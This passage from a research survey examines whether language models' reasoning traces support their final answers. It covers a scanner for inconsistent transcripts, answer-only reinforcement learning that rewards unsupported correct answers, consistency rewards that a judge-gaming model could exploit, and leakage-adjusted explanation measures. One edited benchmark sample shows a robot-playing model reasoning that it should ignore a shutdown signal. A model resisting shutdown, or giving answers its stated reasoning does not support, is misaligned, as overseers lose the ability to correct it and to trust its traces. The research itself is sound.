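Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, took the opposite approach and showed the judge both the reasoning and the answer. The aim was to check saved transcripts of safety evaluations, many of which ask open-ended questions. These have no list of options from which a judge could reconstruct a hidden answer. The scanner, a prompt for a language model, sorts inconsistent transcripts into six subtypes:

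| Subtype | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text only restates the question or makes general remarks |
| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion |
| Reasoning reversal | The reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another |
| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points that the reasoning raised |
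| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer |

Only reversal requires the answer to go against the reasoning's conclusion. Absent, confused and perfunctory reasoning do not entail the answer because they establish too little. Contradictory reasoning entails every answer in formal logic, but no reader would accept it as support.

Santano built a benchmark of 60 transcripts to test the scanner. Fifteen were real and consistent, 32 contained inconsistencies that Santano introduced by editing the reasoning or the answer, eight had no answer to check, and five were borderline. In one of the edited transcripts, a model playing a warehouse robot reasons that it should ignore a shutdown signal, but the altered answer accepts the shutdown.

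With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the scanner caught 71% of the inconsistencies, and 96% of the transcripts it flagged were inconsistent. It caught none of the contradictory reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 63% with many more false alarms, and DeepSeek V4 Flash caught only 39%. These figures may overstate the scanner's accuracy, because Santano revised its prompt many times while testing it on Haiku.

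Santano then scanned transcripts from three models on two larger evaluations, MORU and SAD. MORU has 100 open-ended questions about moral uncertainty. SAD has multiple-choice questions about a model's knowledge of itself, and Santano used three parts of it with 100 questions each.

On MORU, the scanner flagged 0.9% of transcripts from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.0% from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.0% from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On the part of SAD that asks which stage of a model's development a text comes from, it flagged 15.0% for DeepSeek, 26.0% for Gemini and 7.0% for gpt-oss-120b. On questions about a model's influence, it flagged 17.0% for DeepSeek and 6.0% for Gemini.

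Most of these flags were for perfunctory or absent reasoning, and some reflect what the companies reveal more than how the models reason. Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so a thin summary can make the reasoning look perfunctory. In one DeepSeek transcript, the model answered "(B) No" with no reasoning. The scanner classed this as absent reasoning, but there was no explanation for the answer to conflict with.

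Gemini gave a clearer example when asked where a piece of computer code would have appeared in its development. Its reasoning first favoured pretraining, option D. According to the last paragraph of the reasoning summary, however, the framing of the question "points towards an evaluation context", which is option A. Gemini answered D. With only a summary, nobody outside Google can tell whether the full trace switched back to pretraining.

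At least one flag looks like a mistake. When a user asked whether to speed up drilling that might kill unknown organisms, gpt-oss-120b reasoned that it should refuse, considered adding some general remarks, concluded "We'll do a brief refusal," and then gave one. The scanner reported abandoned reasoning, with high confidence, because the general remarks were missing.

Santano also tried GPT-5.4 but dropped it because OpenAI's interface returned no reasoning under the default settings. There appear to be no published hidden-answer rates for the leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders would struggle to measure them, since the method needs the full trace and the models' developers release only a summary or nothing.

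### Rewarding only the final answer

Why would a model that can reason well give an answer that its reasoning doesn't support? One explanation is that its training rewarded the answer alone. Many recent models learn to reason by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer against the known correct one. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same question and scores each against the rest:

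A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

R is the response's reward and A is its advantage. Training makes every token in the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose a model gives eight responses, four with the right answer (R = 1) and four with a wrong one (R = 0). The mean and standard deviation of R are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If two of the right answers follow traces that support a different answer, they still get +1, and training reinforces those traces too. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) print such a response in *Prioritizing the Best*. Its reasoning derives −11, but its final answer is 10, which is correct.

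Bad reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer on multiple-choice questions, because a model can pick the right option by luck. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) points out that, when training rewards only the outcome, a lucky response gets the same reward as a soundly reasoned one.

Answer-only reward does give the model some incentive to follow its trace, as long as the trace's conclusion is right more often than a direct guess. When the guess is more reliable, the model earns more reward by ignoring the trace. This may happen often with images, where a model can recognise the answer but describe the image badly. *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this in models that answer questions about images, where the answer was right more often than the trace when the two disagreed.

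Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found the reverse in Video-R1-7B, a model that reasons about video. On one test, 18.4% of its outputs had correct reasoning but a wrong answer, much like Claude Sonnet 4's errors on the Novel Operator Test. Only 2.5% had wrong reasoning but a right answer. Video-R1 would have scored higher by following its reasoning, so optimising for reward doesn't explain why its answers departed from it. Huang and colleagues note that the reward causes a different problem here, because penalising the wrong answer also penalises the sound reasoning before it.

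### Consistency before and after training

Jia and colleagues tracked whether reasoning traces matched final answers as they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Alibaba's image-and-text model. A judge model extracted each trace's conclusion and compared it with the final answer. When the reward depended only on the answer, the share of inconsistent outputs rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

Over the run, average accuracy on five tests rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of outputs that were both right and consistent rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the net gain therefore came from right answers that the reasoning did not support.

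Huang and colleagues found a smaller decline in the same base model, starting from a version that had already learned from examples of written reasoning. After answer-only training, its consistency fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions with images, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a set of questions about videos. People who checked 50 outputs from each test also found declines, from 88% to 82% on MathVista and from 86% to 82% on MMVU, but these are differences of only three outputs and two.

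*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reported the lowest figure. After answer-only training on questions about household videos, GPT-4.1 judged that 57.9% of the traces sufficiently supported the answer. The paper gives no figure from before training, so we can't conclude that training caused the problem. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When Chen and colleagues removed it, consistency rose to 70.0% even though the reward still depended only on the answer, which suggests that the reward was not the only cause.

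All three studies used the same base model. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four models from different families in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* and got a different result. The models had to decide whether an image was persuasive and explain why. On average, consistency was about two points higher after answer-only training than with no training. The comparison is imperfect because Lee and colleagues applied this training only to the tokens of the answer, not those of the explanation. Training on explanations written by larger models raised consistency about nine points above that of the untrained models.

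The problem also occurs outside images and video. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), models had to answer questions from documents or refuse if the documents lacked the answer. Sometimes a model found enough evidence in its reasoning but still refused. *CLARity* (2025) describes other mismatches after ordinary reinforcement learning. In some outputs, the model ruled out every option in its reasoning and then chose one of them. In others, it accepted several options in its reasoning but included only some of them in its answer.

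### Rewarding consistency

If answer-only reward leaves the trace free to drift, an obvious remedy is to reward agreement as well. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this:

- Cao and colleagues treat the problem as NLI. The premise is the question and the trace, the hypothesis is "The final answer is" followed by the model's answer, and a small classifier estimates whether the first entails the second.
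- Chen and colleagues give a bonus to correct responses if a slowly updated copy of the model, after reading the trace, finds the answer likely.
- Huang and colleagues feed the trace back to the model with the answer options in a new order. The model gets the full reward only if it gives the same correct answer both times.
- Jia and colleagues have a language model rank all the correct responses to a question by the quality of their reasoning, and move reward from the worst to the best.

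The table gives the percentage of consistent outputs from versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with and without the extra reward.

| Study and test | Answer-only reward | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, household videos | 57.9 | 82.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, MathVista | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| Huang and colleagues, MMVU | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Cao and colleagues, MathVista | 90.1 | 93.5 |
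| Cao and colleagues, PuzzleVQA | 83.7 | 96.6 |

Chen and colleagues also dropped the penalty on drift, which may account for about half of the 24.5-point gain in the first row. Jia and colleagues' ranking raised the share of outputs that were both right and consistent from 47.4% to 54.7%, and average accuracy from 53.6% to 55.9%.

Smaller models benefited less from the reward. Cao and colleagues trained four models and tested each on five sets of questions. Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and all three increases were in models with two or three billion parameters. The smallest model was inconsistent on 100% of PuzzleVQA without the reward and 99.9% with it. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write traces with too little content for the reward to improve.

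On PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, the reward made traces more consistent with answers but barely improved accuracy. In the 7B model, correct answers with inconsistent traces fell from 12.9% of outputs to 2.85%, while accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.6%. Swapping the sentences on SYNTH had a similar effect.

A strong consistency reward can lower accuracy. When Cao and colleagues added the accuracy and consistency rewards, inconsistency on PuzzleVQA dropped to 0.55%, but accuracy fell to 75.3%. They attribute the drop in accuracy to what happens late in training, when most responses in a group have the same correctness and the consistency score decides which ones the model learns from. To fix this, they computed the advantage for each reward separately and then combined the two.

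The reward can also favour wrong answers that match their traces. According to *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), a model's confidence in its own answer after a trace mostly reflects agreement between the two, so rewarding it would reinforce confident mistakes. The paper's method therefore scores each trace by how well it supports the correct answer. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their bonus only to correct responses.

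None of these rewards fully prevents a trace from counting as consistent just because it states the answer at the end. Jia and colleagues' ranking comes closest, because the judge also assesses the quality of the reasoning. Cao and colleagues labeled their data by having GPT-5 simply extract the trace's conclusion and compare it with the answer. They trained the classifier that supplied the reward on those labels, so a model could score well by learning what GPT-5 accepts.

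Huang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, which guards against one such shortcut, a trace that merely names a letter. They also used shuffling as a test. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the same answer after shuffling in only 5.9% of cases on one set of video questions, far below the 25% that random guessing among four options would give. The model may still have been following its traces. Many ended with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", and a model that followed such a trace would choose C again even though C now stood for something else.

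### When model judges agree with people

Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 and three people judge whether each explanation supported its label. GPT-5 matched the people's majority verdict with 99.6% balanced accuracy, which gives both verdicts equal weight. The people also agreed with each other almost perfectly. The explanations were easy to judge because there were only two labels and larger models had written the explanations after seeing the correct one.

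GPT-5 did much worse at judging whether an explanation accurately described the image, where its agreement with people (kappa) was only 0.145. Kappa rose to 0.418 with better instructions and a newer model, GPT-6-astra. A model that reliably compares a conclusion with an answer may therefore be poor at judging the reasons given for that conclusion.

Cao and colleagues' classifier matched GPT-5's labels 97.3% of the time on puzzles but only 81.0% on mathematics. Puzzle traces often state their conclusions outright, while a judge may have to recognise that two expressions are equal or finish an incomplete calculation to identify the conclusion of a mathematical trace.

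Even a good judge can mislead when inconsistency is rare. Suppose that 2% of traces are inconsistent, and that a judge catches 71% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the consistent ones. It will report a rate of

0.71 × 2% + 0.02 × 98% ≈ 3.4%

and more than half of its flags will be wrong. Santano's benchmark could easily miss a false alarm rate of that size, because it has only 15 plainly consistent transcripts. The English rates in *Beg to Differ* are all between 0.9% and 3.2%, low enough for false alarms to make up much of them.

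## Probability measures of how far an explanation supports its answer

Some researchers measure how much an explanation changes the probability of its answer, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish weak reasons from conclusive ones, and few explanations are conclusive. For example, a detailed description of the room in a hotel review is a reason to think the writer stayed there, but it doesn't prove that they did.

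Such a measure can also detect explanations that would support the opposite answer equally well. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) shows two GPT-4 explanations for one hotel review, one arguing that the review is truthful and the other that it is deceptive. Both cite the review's positive language. A reader who saw only one might accept it, much as readers may accept explanations of science questions that give no reason to prefer the correct option.

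### The change in log-odds

Zhao and Daumé start from the weight of evidence, which *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) defines for a hypothesis h and evidence e as

woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The value is positive if the evidence makes the hypothesis more likely and negative if the evidence makes it less likely. Here the evidence is the explanation and the hypothesis is the model's answer. If a model is four times as likely to write a given explanation for "truthful" as for "deceptive", the explanation scores log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. If the model is equally likely to write the explanation for either answer, the score is 0.

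The probability of a long explanation is the product of many small probabilities, so it depends on length and is hard to estimate well. For their experiments, Zhao and Daumé used Bayes' rule to turn the comparison around. With q for the question, a for the answer, ¬a for the rival answer and e for the explanation, the adjusted score is

C′(e) = log [P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(¬a | q)]

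The first term is the log-odds of the answer when the model has the explanation, and the second is the log-odds when it has only the question. These invented cases show how the score behaves:

| Chance of the answer without the explanation | With the explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | log 19 − log 1.5 = 2.54 |
| 60% | 90% | log 9 − log 1.5 = 1.79 |
| 90% | 90% | log 9 − log 9 = 0 |
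| 99% | 95% | log 19 − log 99 = −1.65 |

In the last row, the model still gives its answer a 95% chance after reading the explanation. But the odds have fallen from 99:1 to 19:1, so the explanation counts as evidence against the answer. Zhao and Daumé call an explanation inconsistent if it scores below 0 and consistent only if it scores above 2, which requires multiplying the odds by more than 7.4. The explanation in the second row raises the answer's chance from 60% to 90% but still falls between the two thresholds.

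The score does not measure entailment. If a model is already certain from the SYNTH passage that Mary hangs out with a student, the two facts that prove it add little to that certainty, so a valid explanation can score about 0.

### Explanations of fake-review verdicts

Zhao and Daumé applied the score to fake-review detection, which is neither question answering from a passage nor NLI. A model reads a review, decides whether it is truthful or deceptive, and then gives its reasons. They used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon, with half of each set deceptive, and three open-weight models: Mistral 7B, Llama-2 13B and Yi-1.5 9B. The models did little better than guessing at first, so Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned them on labelled reviews until they reached F1 scores of 93% to 94%.

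Mistral's explanations were inconsistent in 85.6% of cases by the adjusted score, compared with 75.4% for Llama-2 and 61.7% for Yi. This means each model was usually less confident in its answer when given its own explanation.

One of Mistral's explanations shows how this can happen. A guest complained about a cramped room and said that any Holiday Inn Express had been better. Mistral judged the review truthful. Its first reason was that the guest had suggested an alternative hotel, "a practical and often truthful element in a hotel review". The explanation scored −2.7. Zhao and Daumé point out that praise for a rival hotel is often a sign of a deceptive review.

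Mistral copied that reason from its prompt. The prompt contained one worked example, written by GPT-4, in which a guest preferred Trump Tower, and it gave the same reason in nearly the same words. When a model imitates another model's explanation, its own probabilities may well be inconsistent with the reason it copied.

The scoring method may also have lowered the scores. Each fine-tuned model scored its own explanations, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how an explanation affects that model's confidence. But the models had been fine-tuned to give a label directly after a review. Inserting several sentences of analysis between the two made the prompt unfamiliar, which alone could reduce a model's confidence, whatever the sentences said.

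Mistral's average score on hotel reviews was −5.6, which would reduce 99.9% confidence in an answer to 79%. When Zhao and Daumé sampled 80 explanations for each training review, the best for each review still averaged only −2.1 for Mistral on hotels. At least one explanation in 80 probably gave a decent reason, so some of the drop may come from the format. Replacing the explanation with neutral text would show how much.

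The wording of the scoring prompt also affected the scores. Zhao and Daumé compared three versions of the prompt and found moderate to strong rank correlations between the scores they produced. For the least similar pair of versions with Mistral, the correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.21 and 0.33. At the midpoint of 0.27, the two versions would rank a pair of explanations in the same order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

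These rates of 62% to 86% aren't comparable with the 4.8% of InstructGPT's answer-first explanations that failed the SYNTH rule in 2022. The SYNTH rule tests whether stated facts prove an answer, while the adjusted score tests whether a text raises or lowers one model's confidence, so an explanation could pass either test and fail the other. Many clues that a review is fake are weak or could suggest either answer, so they can't be used to write a proof.

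### Training models to score higher

Zhao and Daumé then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the models to write explanations with higher scores. DPO makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each of many pairs and less likely to produce the other. For each review, they paired some of the highest-scoring of the 80 sampled explanations with some of the lowest-scoring. The table gives the average scores before and after this training. The original fine-tuned models computed both sets of scores.

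| Model | Hotel reviews: before, after | Product reviews: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −5.6, −0.5 | −6.5, −3.7 |
| Llama-2 | −3.9, 2.7 | −4.4, −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 1.3, 5.1 | −1.7, 0.1 |

All six averages rose, and Zhao and Daumé report the gains as 43.1% to 292.3%. These percentages are misleading because each is the gain divided by the size of the starting score. Mistral's 43.1% is a rise from −6.5 to −3.7, so its average explanation still counted against its answer. Yi's 292.3% is a gain of 3.8 points on hotel reviews, and the percentage is large because Yi started close to zero. Llama-2 gained 6.6 points on the same reviews, but this comes to only 169%. After training, only two of the six averages were above 2.

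Zhao and Daumé tested indirectly whether the new explanations were also more faithful. They trained a student model on 10 or 20 reviews, together with the first model's verdicts and explanations, and then had it predict the first model's verdicts on new reviews without explanations. They reasoned that faithful explanations should help the student learn how the first model decides. Students trained on the DPO explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 F1 points higher than students trained on the earlier ones.

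The 9.7-point gain came from Yi on product reviews, where results with 10 training reviews varied widely from run to run. With 20 reviews, the gain was 5.5 points. A student could also benefit from any good description of fake reviews, even if the first model didn't rely on what it describes. Zhao and Daumé treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness, but a higher score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful.

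The printed examples suggest that scores also rose because the new explanations state the answer at the start. Before DPO, Mistral's explanation of the cramped-room review began directly with its first reason. Afterwards it began "The review is truthful for the following reasons", and its score rose from −2.7 to 2.0. In a Llama-2 example, the new explanation also opens by saying there are "three main reasons why the review is deceptive", which the old one did not. Two examples can't show how common this was, but a model that reads "the review is truthful" just before choosing a label will probably become more confident in "truthful".

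### Explanations that repeat the answer

Explanations that merely repeat the answer can also score well on measures like this one, a problem researchers had run into well before 2025. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a second model, the simulator, to predict a first model's answers. They estimated that the simulator could recover the answer from a human-written explanation alone about 85% of the time for CommonsenseQA and nearly always for e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues had already found the same for e-SNLI.

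They did not regard such leakage as a fault in itself, because a good explanation also leads the reader to its answer, but they wanted to know what else the explanation contributed. For each item, they checked whether the simulator predicted the answer correctly with and without the explanation. They then split the items by whether the explanation alone revealed the answer, averaged the gain from the explanation in each group, and took the mean of the two averages.

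Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% to 100%, while the other 10 don't leak it and lower accuracy from 80% to 70%. The average gain over all 100 is 17 points. The leakage-adjusted gain is (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points, because it weights the two groups equally.

Human explanations scored 14.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 4.3 on SNLI by this measure. One model wrote its explanations without conditioning on its answer, and these scored −15.8 on SNLI, even though the simulator predicted the model's answers 93.7% of the time when given both the sentence pair and the explanation. The model's explanations that did not give away its answer tended to mislead the simulator.

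Hase and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked its answer, while the leakage-adjusted scores did not correlate well with the ratings. Human judges may therefore also give explanations credit for repeating the answer.

Sorting explanations into two groups is crude, since a careful argument that makes its conclusion obvious lands in the same group as "the answer is B". Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, instead subtract what a bare restatement would contribute. For the question of where mushrooms can be kept fresh, the restatement is that they can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. If r is the explanation, b the restatement and y the answer, the score is

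REV = log P(y | r, b) − log P(y | b)

with each probability coming from a model trained on that kind of input. An explanation that only repeats the answer should score about 0.

This measure works poorly when the restatement already makes the answer clear. Human explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA, but only 0.08 on e-SNLI, where model-written ones stayed below 0.01. The NLI restatement has the form "a dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach". The word "indicates" reveals the label, so even an excellent explanation could add almost nothing. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the low e-SNLI scores to the empty templates that many of its explanations follow.

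Chen and colleagues also scored explanations that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA wrote before answering commonsense questions. Most scores were positive, and they were similar for right and wrong answers. LaMDA's explanations averaged 0.99 and text-davinci-002's 0.92, although LaMDA answered fewer questions correctly (59%, compared with 77%).

### How RORA discounts repetition

*RORA* measures what an explanation contributes after its leaking words have lost their value as clues. Let X be the question, Y the answer, R the explanation and R_L the part of it that leaks the answer. The score is

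S(R) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R without R_L)

H is how uncertain a model of a given kind remains about the answer, measured as the average of −log P(answer). The score is therefore the average gain in the answer's log-probability when the model can use everything in the explanation except the leak.

Simply deleting the leaking words would not work. In English, for example, a gap before a verb can itself suggest that a "not" is missing. RORA takes three steps instead:

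1. Find the leak. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Being small, it is likely to rely on shortcuts, so the words that most affect its predictions are probably leaks.
2. Rewrite the leak. Another model fills in those words once for each possible answer, which produces one version of the explanation that hints at "true" and another that hints at "false". The correct answer stays the same for both.
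3. Train an evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty if it does not do equally well on each. Because the leaking words now point to the wrong answer as often as the right one, the evaluator learns to ignore them.

RORA's main test used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation is that Norris is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The test compared the human explanations with versions that added "The answer is True" or "The answer is False", with that sentence alone, and with the question and answer reworded as a statement. A similar test used ECQA.

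| Explanation | StrategyQA, leaks not removed | StrategyQA, RORA | ECQA, RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.121 | 0.115 | 1.30 |
| Human-written, plus the answer | 0.673 | 0.119 | 1.33 |
| Question and answer as a statement | 0.505 | 0.043 | 0.325 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.025 |

Without the correction, stating the answer alone scored 0.673, more than five times as high as a real explanation. That is nearly the maximum, since a model that starts at fifty-fifty between two answers can gain at most log 2, or 0.693. With the correction, the answer alone scored close to zero, and adding the answer to a good explanation left the explanation's score almost unchanged.

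The designers also had models explain the correct StrategyQA answers. On RORA, GPT-4 scored 0.283, GPT-3.5 0.253, Llama-2 7B 0.100 and Flan-T5 Large 0.061, and crowdworkers ranked the models in the same order. The human explanations scored lower than those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, probably because they list the necessary facts without spelling out the reasoning. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with the crowdworkers' ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is clearly higher but still modest, so RORA is better suited to comparing models than to judging a single explanation.

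RORA is a useful second check on explanations that pass a test of entailment, such as InstructGPT's "True, because two people are outside a truck." It does not measure entailment itself, because "The answer is True" entails its answer but scores close to zero. It also does not test whether an explanation is true.

Some studies of long reasoning traces measure where the answer first appears. An answer near the beginning suggests that the model is arguing towards a result it already has, while one at the end may be the conclusion of the reasoning. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds the earliest segment that states the full correct answer, using a judge model instructed not to solve the problem or combine partial hints. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), models that had seen the correct answer stated it in the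 first fifth of the trace 47.4% of the time, compared with 26.6% for models that had not. When the models that had seen the answer were told to derive it first, their rate fell to 36.0%.

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) scores traces that models write to fit a given answer, and finds that a small fraction of them make that answer less predictable.

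### Do labels and explanations break together?

The measures above examine the text of an explanation. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) instead looked for a link inside the model between how it produces the label and how it produces the explanation. They trained T5-Base, a Google model with 220 million parameters, to write a label followed by an explanation, and tested it on e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA.

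In their first test, they added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the noise damaged only the labels or only the explanations, the two could not be closely linked. One question asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. Up to a noise variance of 15, T5 answered "have fun" and gave a suitable explanation. At 20, it produced neither a proper answer nor a sensible explanation, only fragments that included "a hamburger is a hamburger". On average, labels and explanations also both held up at low noise and both failed at about 20.

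This is weak evidence of a link. Two unrelated networks would also fail together if both received the same garbled question. The test could have shown that labels and explanations were completely separate, but passing it does not show that they share any reasoning. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the property as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

In a second, more specific test, they identified the input words that most affected the label, masked them, retrained the model and measured the quality of its explanations. They also did the reverse, masking the words that most affected the explanation and measuring label accuracy. In both cases, masking these words reduced performance more than masking random ones. But some words matter however the problem is solved, so two separate systems might depend on the same ones.

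They measured explanation quality by how much an explanation helped another model predict the correct label, not the label T5 had chosen. If noise made T5 switch to a wrong label and write a convincing explanation for it, that explanation would count as bad. Some of the apparent joint failure could therefore have come from explanations that still fitted their labels.

Chen and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated the noise test with a larger T5 model and scored its explanations against the labels the model predicted. When the model answered first, its accuracy fell as the noise increased, but its REV scores did not fall much until the variance reached about 20. Under some noise, it gave wrong answers and then generated plausible explanations for them. The explanations depended on the labels, but only in the way that InstructGPT's answer-first explanations fitted its wrong answers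 on SYNTH.

In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) tested the measures by using the model's own label as the explanation. No explanation could be more consistent with the label, so a sound measure should give it a very high score. On e-SNLI, the kind of measure Wiegreffe and colleagues used gave it −1.7 points on average. A measure similar to that of Hase and colleagues, but without the adjustment for leakage, gave it 9.1. Because of their pretraining, the simulators could usually guess the label from the sentence pair alone, so any explanation could add little. With simulators trained from scratch, the score was 54.8.

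Chan and colleagues recommend moving beyond measures of agreement between label and explanation, because an explanation that only restates the label scores highest on them but reveals very little about anyone's reasoning. One alternative is to test whether an explanation helps predict how the model will answer a different question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does this with a predictor that always sees the model's answer to the original question, with or without the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats that answer adds no information. The explanations still improved the predictions, and for Alibaba's Qwen models, the explanations in the response to the user helped more than the reasoning traces did.

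## What a failed entailment says about whether the answer is right

People who use a model's answer mostly want to know whether it is right. An explanation could help them by making the model more accurate or by showing them which answers to trust. Ye and Durrett measured both effects.

### Accuracy with and without explanations

The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over five sets of worked examples for InstructGPT and three for the other models. "None" means the worked examples contained only answers.

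| Model | Explanation | SYNTH | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | None | 40.5 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| OPT | Before the answer | 29.6 | 52.6 | 39.3 |
| OPT | After the answer | 40.2 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | None | 49.5 | 49.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3 | Before the answer | 47.1 | 54.1 | 40.4 |
| GPT-3 | After the answer | 51.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | None | 54.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| InstructGPT | Before the answer | 58.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
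| InstructGPT | After the answer | 53.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | None | 72.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| text-davinci-002 | Before the answer | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | After the answer | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

Explanations did little for the first three models and sometimes hurt them. InstructGPT gained at most 5.0 points, and explaining first cost it 15.0 points on e-SNLI. OPT lost 10.9 points on SYNTH in the same order. (The running text of Ye and Durrett's paper puts InstructGPT's gain on HotpotQA at 56.8 to 59.4, but those figures belong to e-SNLI.)

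Text-davinci-002 gained 14.9, 4.7 and 6.5 points on the three datasets when it explained before answering. Only the 14.9-point gain is clearly larger than the variation between sets of worked examples. The 4.7-point gain, on HotpotQA, is slightly smaller than the 5.0 points that GPT-3 and InstructGPT each gained.

Ye and Durrett pointed out that earlier work had found large benefits on program-like tasks, such as adding integers, while their own tasks involved reading. Durrett's group later tested this distinction more widely in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which collected 110 papers' results from 1,218 comparisons between answering directly and reasoning step by step first. Reasoning added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. In the group's own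 experiments with 14 models, reasoning gave no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions. SYNTH is closer to the symbolic tasks because a short program can solve it, which may be why text-davinci-002 gained most there.

Models trained to think before they answer can gain more on reading tasks. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested Claude on sentences with nested clauses, like the one in the title. When the sentences were complex and described something implausible, thinking raised accuracy by 48.9 points on easy questions and 45.2 on hard ones.

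Misleading information in the prompt can cancel the benefit of thinking. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), thinking added 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for a Hunyuan model when the prompt contained only the question. With misleading information added, Qwen gained only two or three points, and Hunyuan did worse with thinking than without it when there were two misleading passages.

### Right answers without entailment

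How often is an answer right when its explanation does not entail it? Ye and Durrett do not report this, but it follows from their percentages by the arithmetic used above for text-davinci-002 on SYNTH. If A of the 250 answers are right, C explanations entail their answers and the two agree in M outputs, the number of outputs that are both right and entailing is

(M − 250 + A + C) / 2

When InstructGPT explained before answering 250 HotpotQA questions, it got 155 right, and its explanation entailed its answer in 228 cases. In 171 cases, either the answer was right and entailed or it was neither. These totals imply that InstructGPT was right in 152 of the 228 cases where the explanation entailed the answer, and in only 3 of the 22 where it did not. The same calculation gives the breakdown for factuality if the number of factual explanations replaces the number that entailed the answer.

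All the counts in the next table are derived this way. Each cell gives the number of right answers among the outputs whose explanations passed or failed the check.

| Model, dataset and order | Entails the answer | Does not entail it | Factual | Not factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA, explanation first | 152 of 228 (67%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 152 of 199 (76%) | 3 of 51 (6%) |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA, answer first | 129 of 205 (63%) | 6 of 45 (13%) | 126 of 173 (73%) | 9 of 77 (12%) |
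| InstructGPT, SYNTH, explanation first | 115 of 162 (71%) | 31 of 88 (35%) | 122 of 182 (67%) | 24 of 68 (35%) |
| InstructGPT, SYNTH, answer first | 134 of 238 (56%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 120 of 129 (93%) | 17 of 121 (14%) |
| OPT, SYNTH, explanation first | 45 of 118 (38%) | 30 of 132 (23%) | 66 of 193 (34%) | 9 of 57 (16%) |
| OPT, SYNTH, answer first | 88 of 203 (43%) | 11 of 47 (23%) | 91 of 160 (57%) | 8 of 90 (9%) |
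| GPT-3, SYNTH, explanation first | 91 of 162 (56%) | 26 of 88 (30%) | 91 of 148 (61%) | 26 of 102 (25%) |
| GPT-3, SYNTH, answer first | 117 of 208 (56%) | 14 of 42 (33%) | 104 of 131 (79%) | 27 of 119 (23%) |
| text-davinci-002, SYNTH, explanation first | 195 of 213 (92%) | 20 of 37 (54%) | 211 of 229 (92%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
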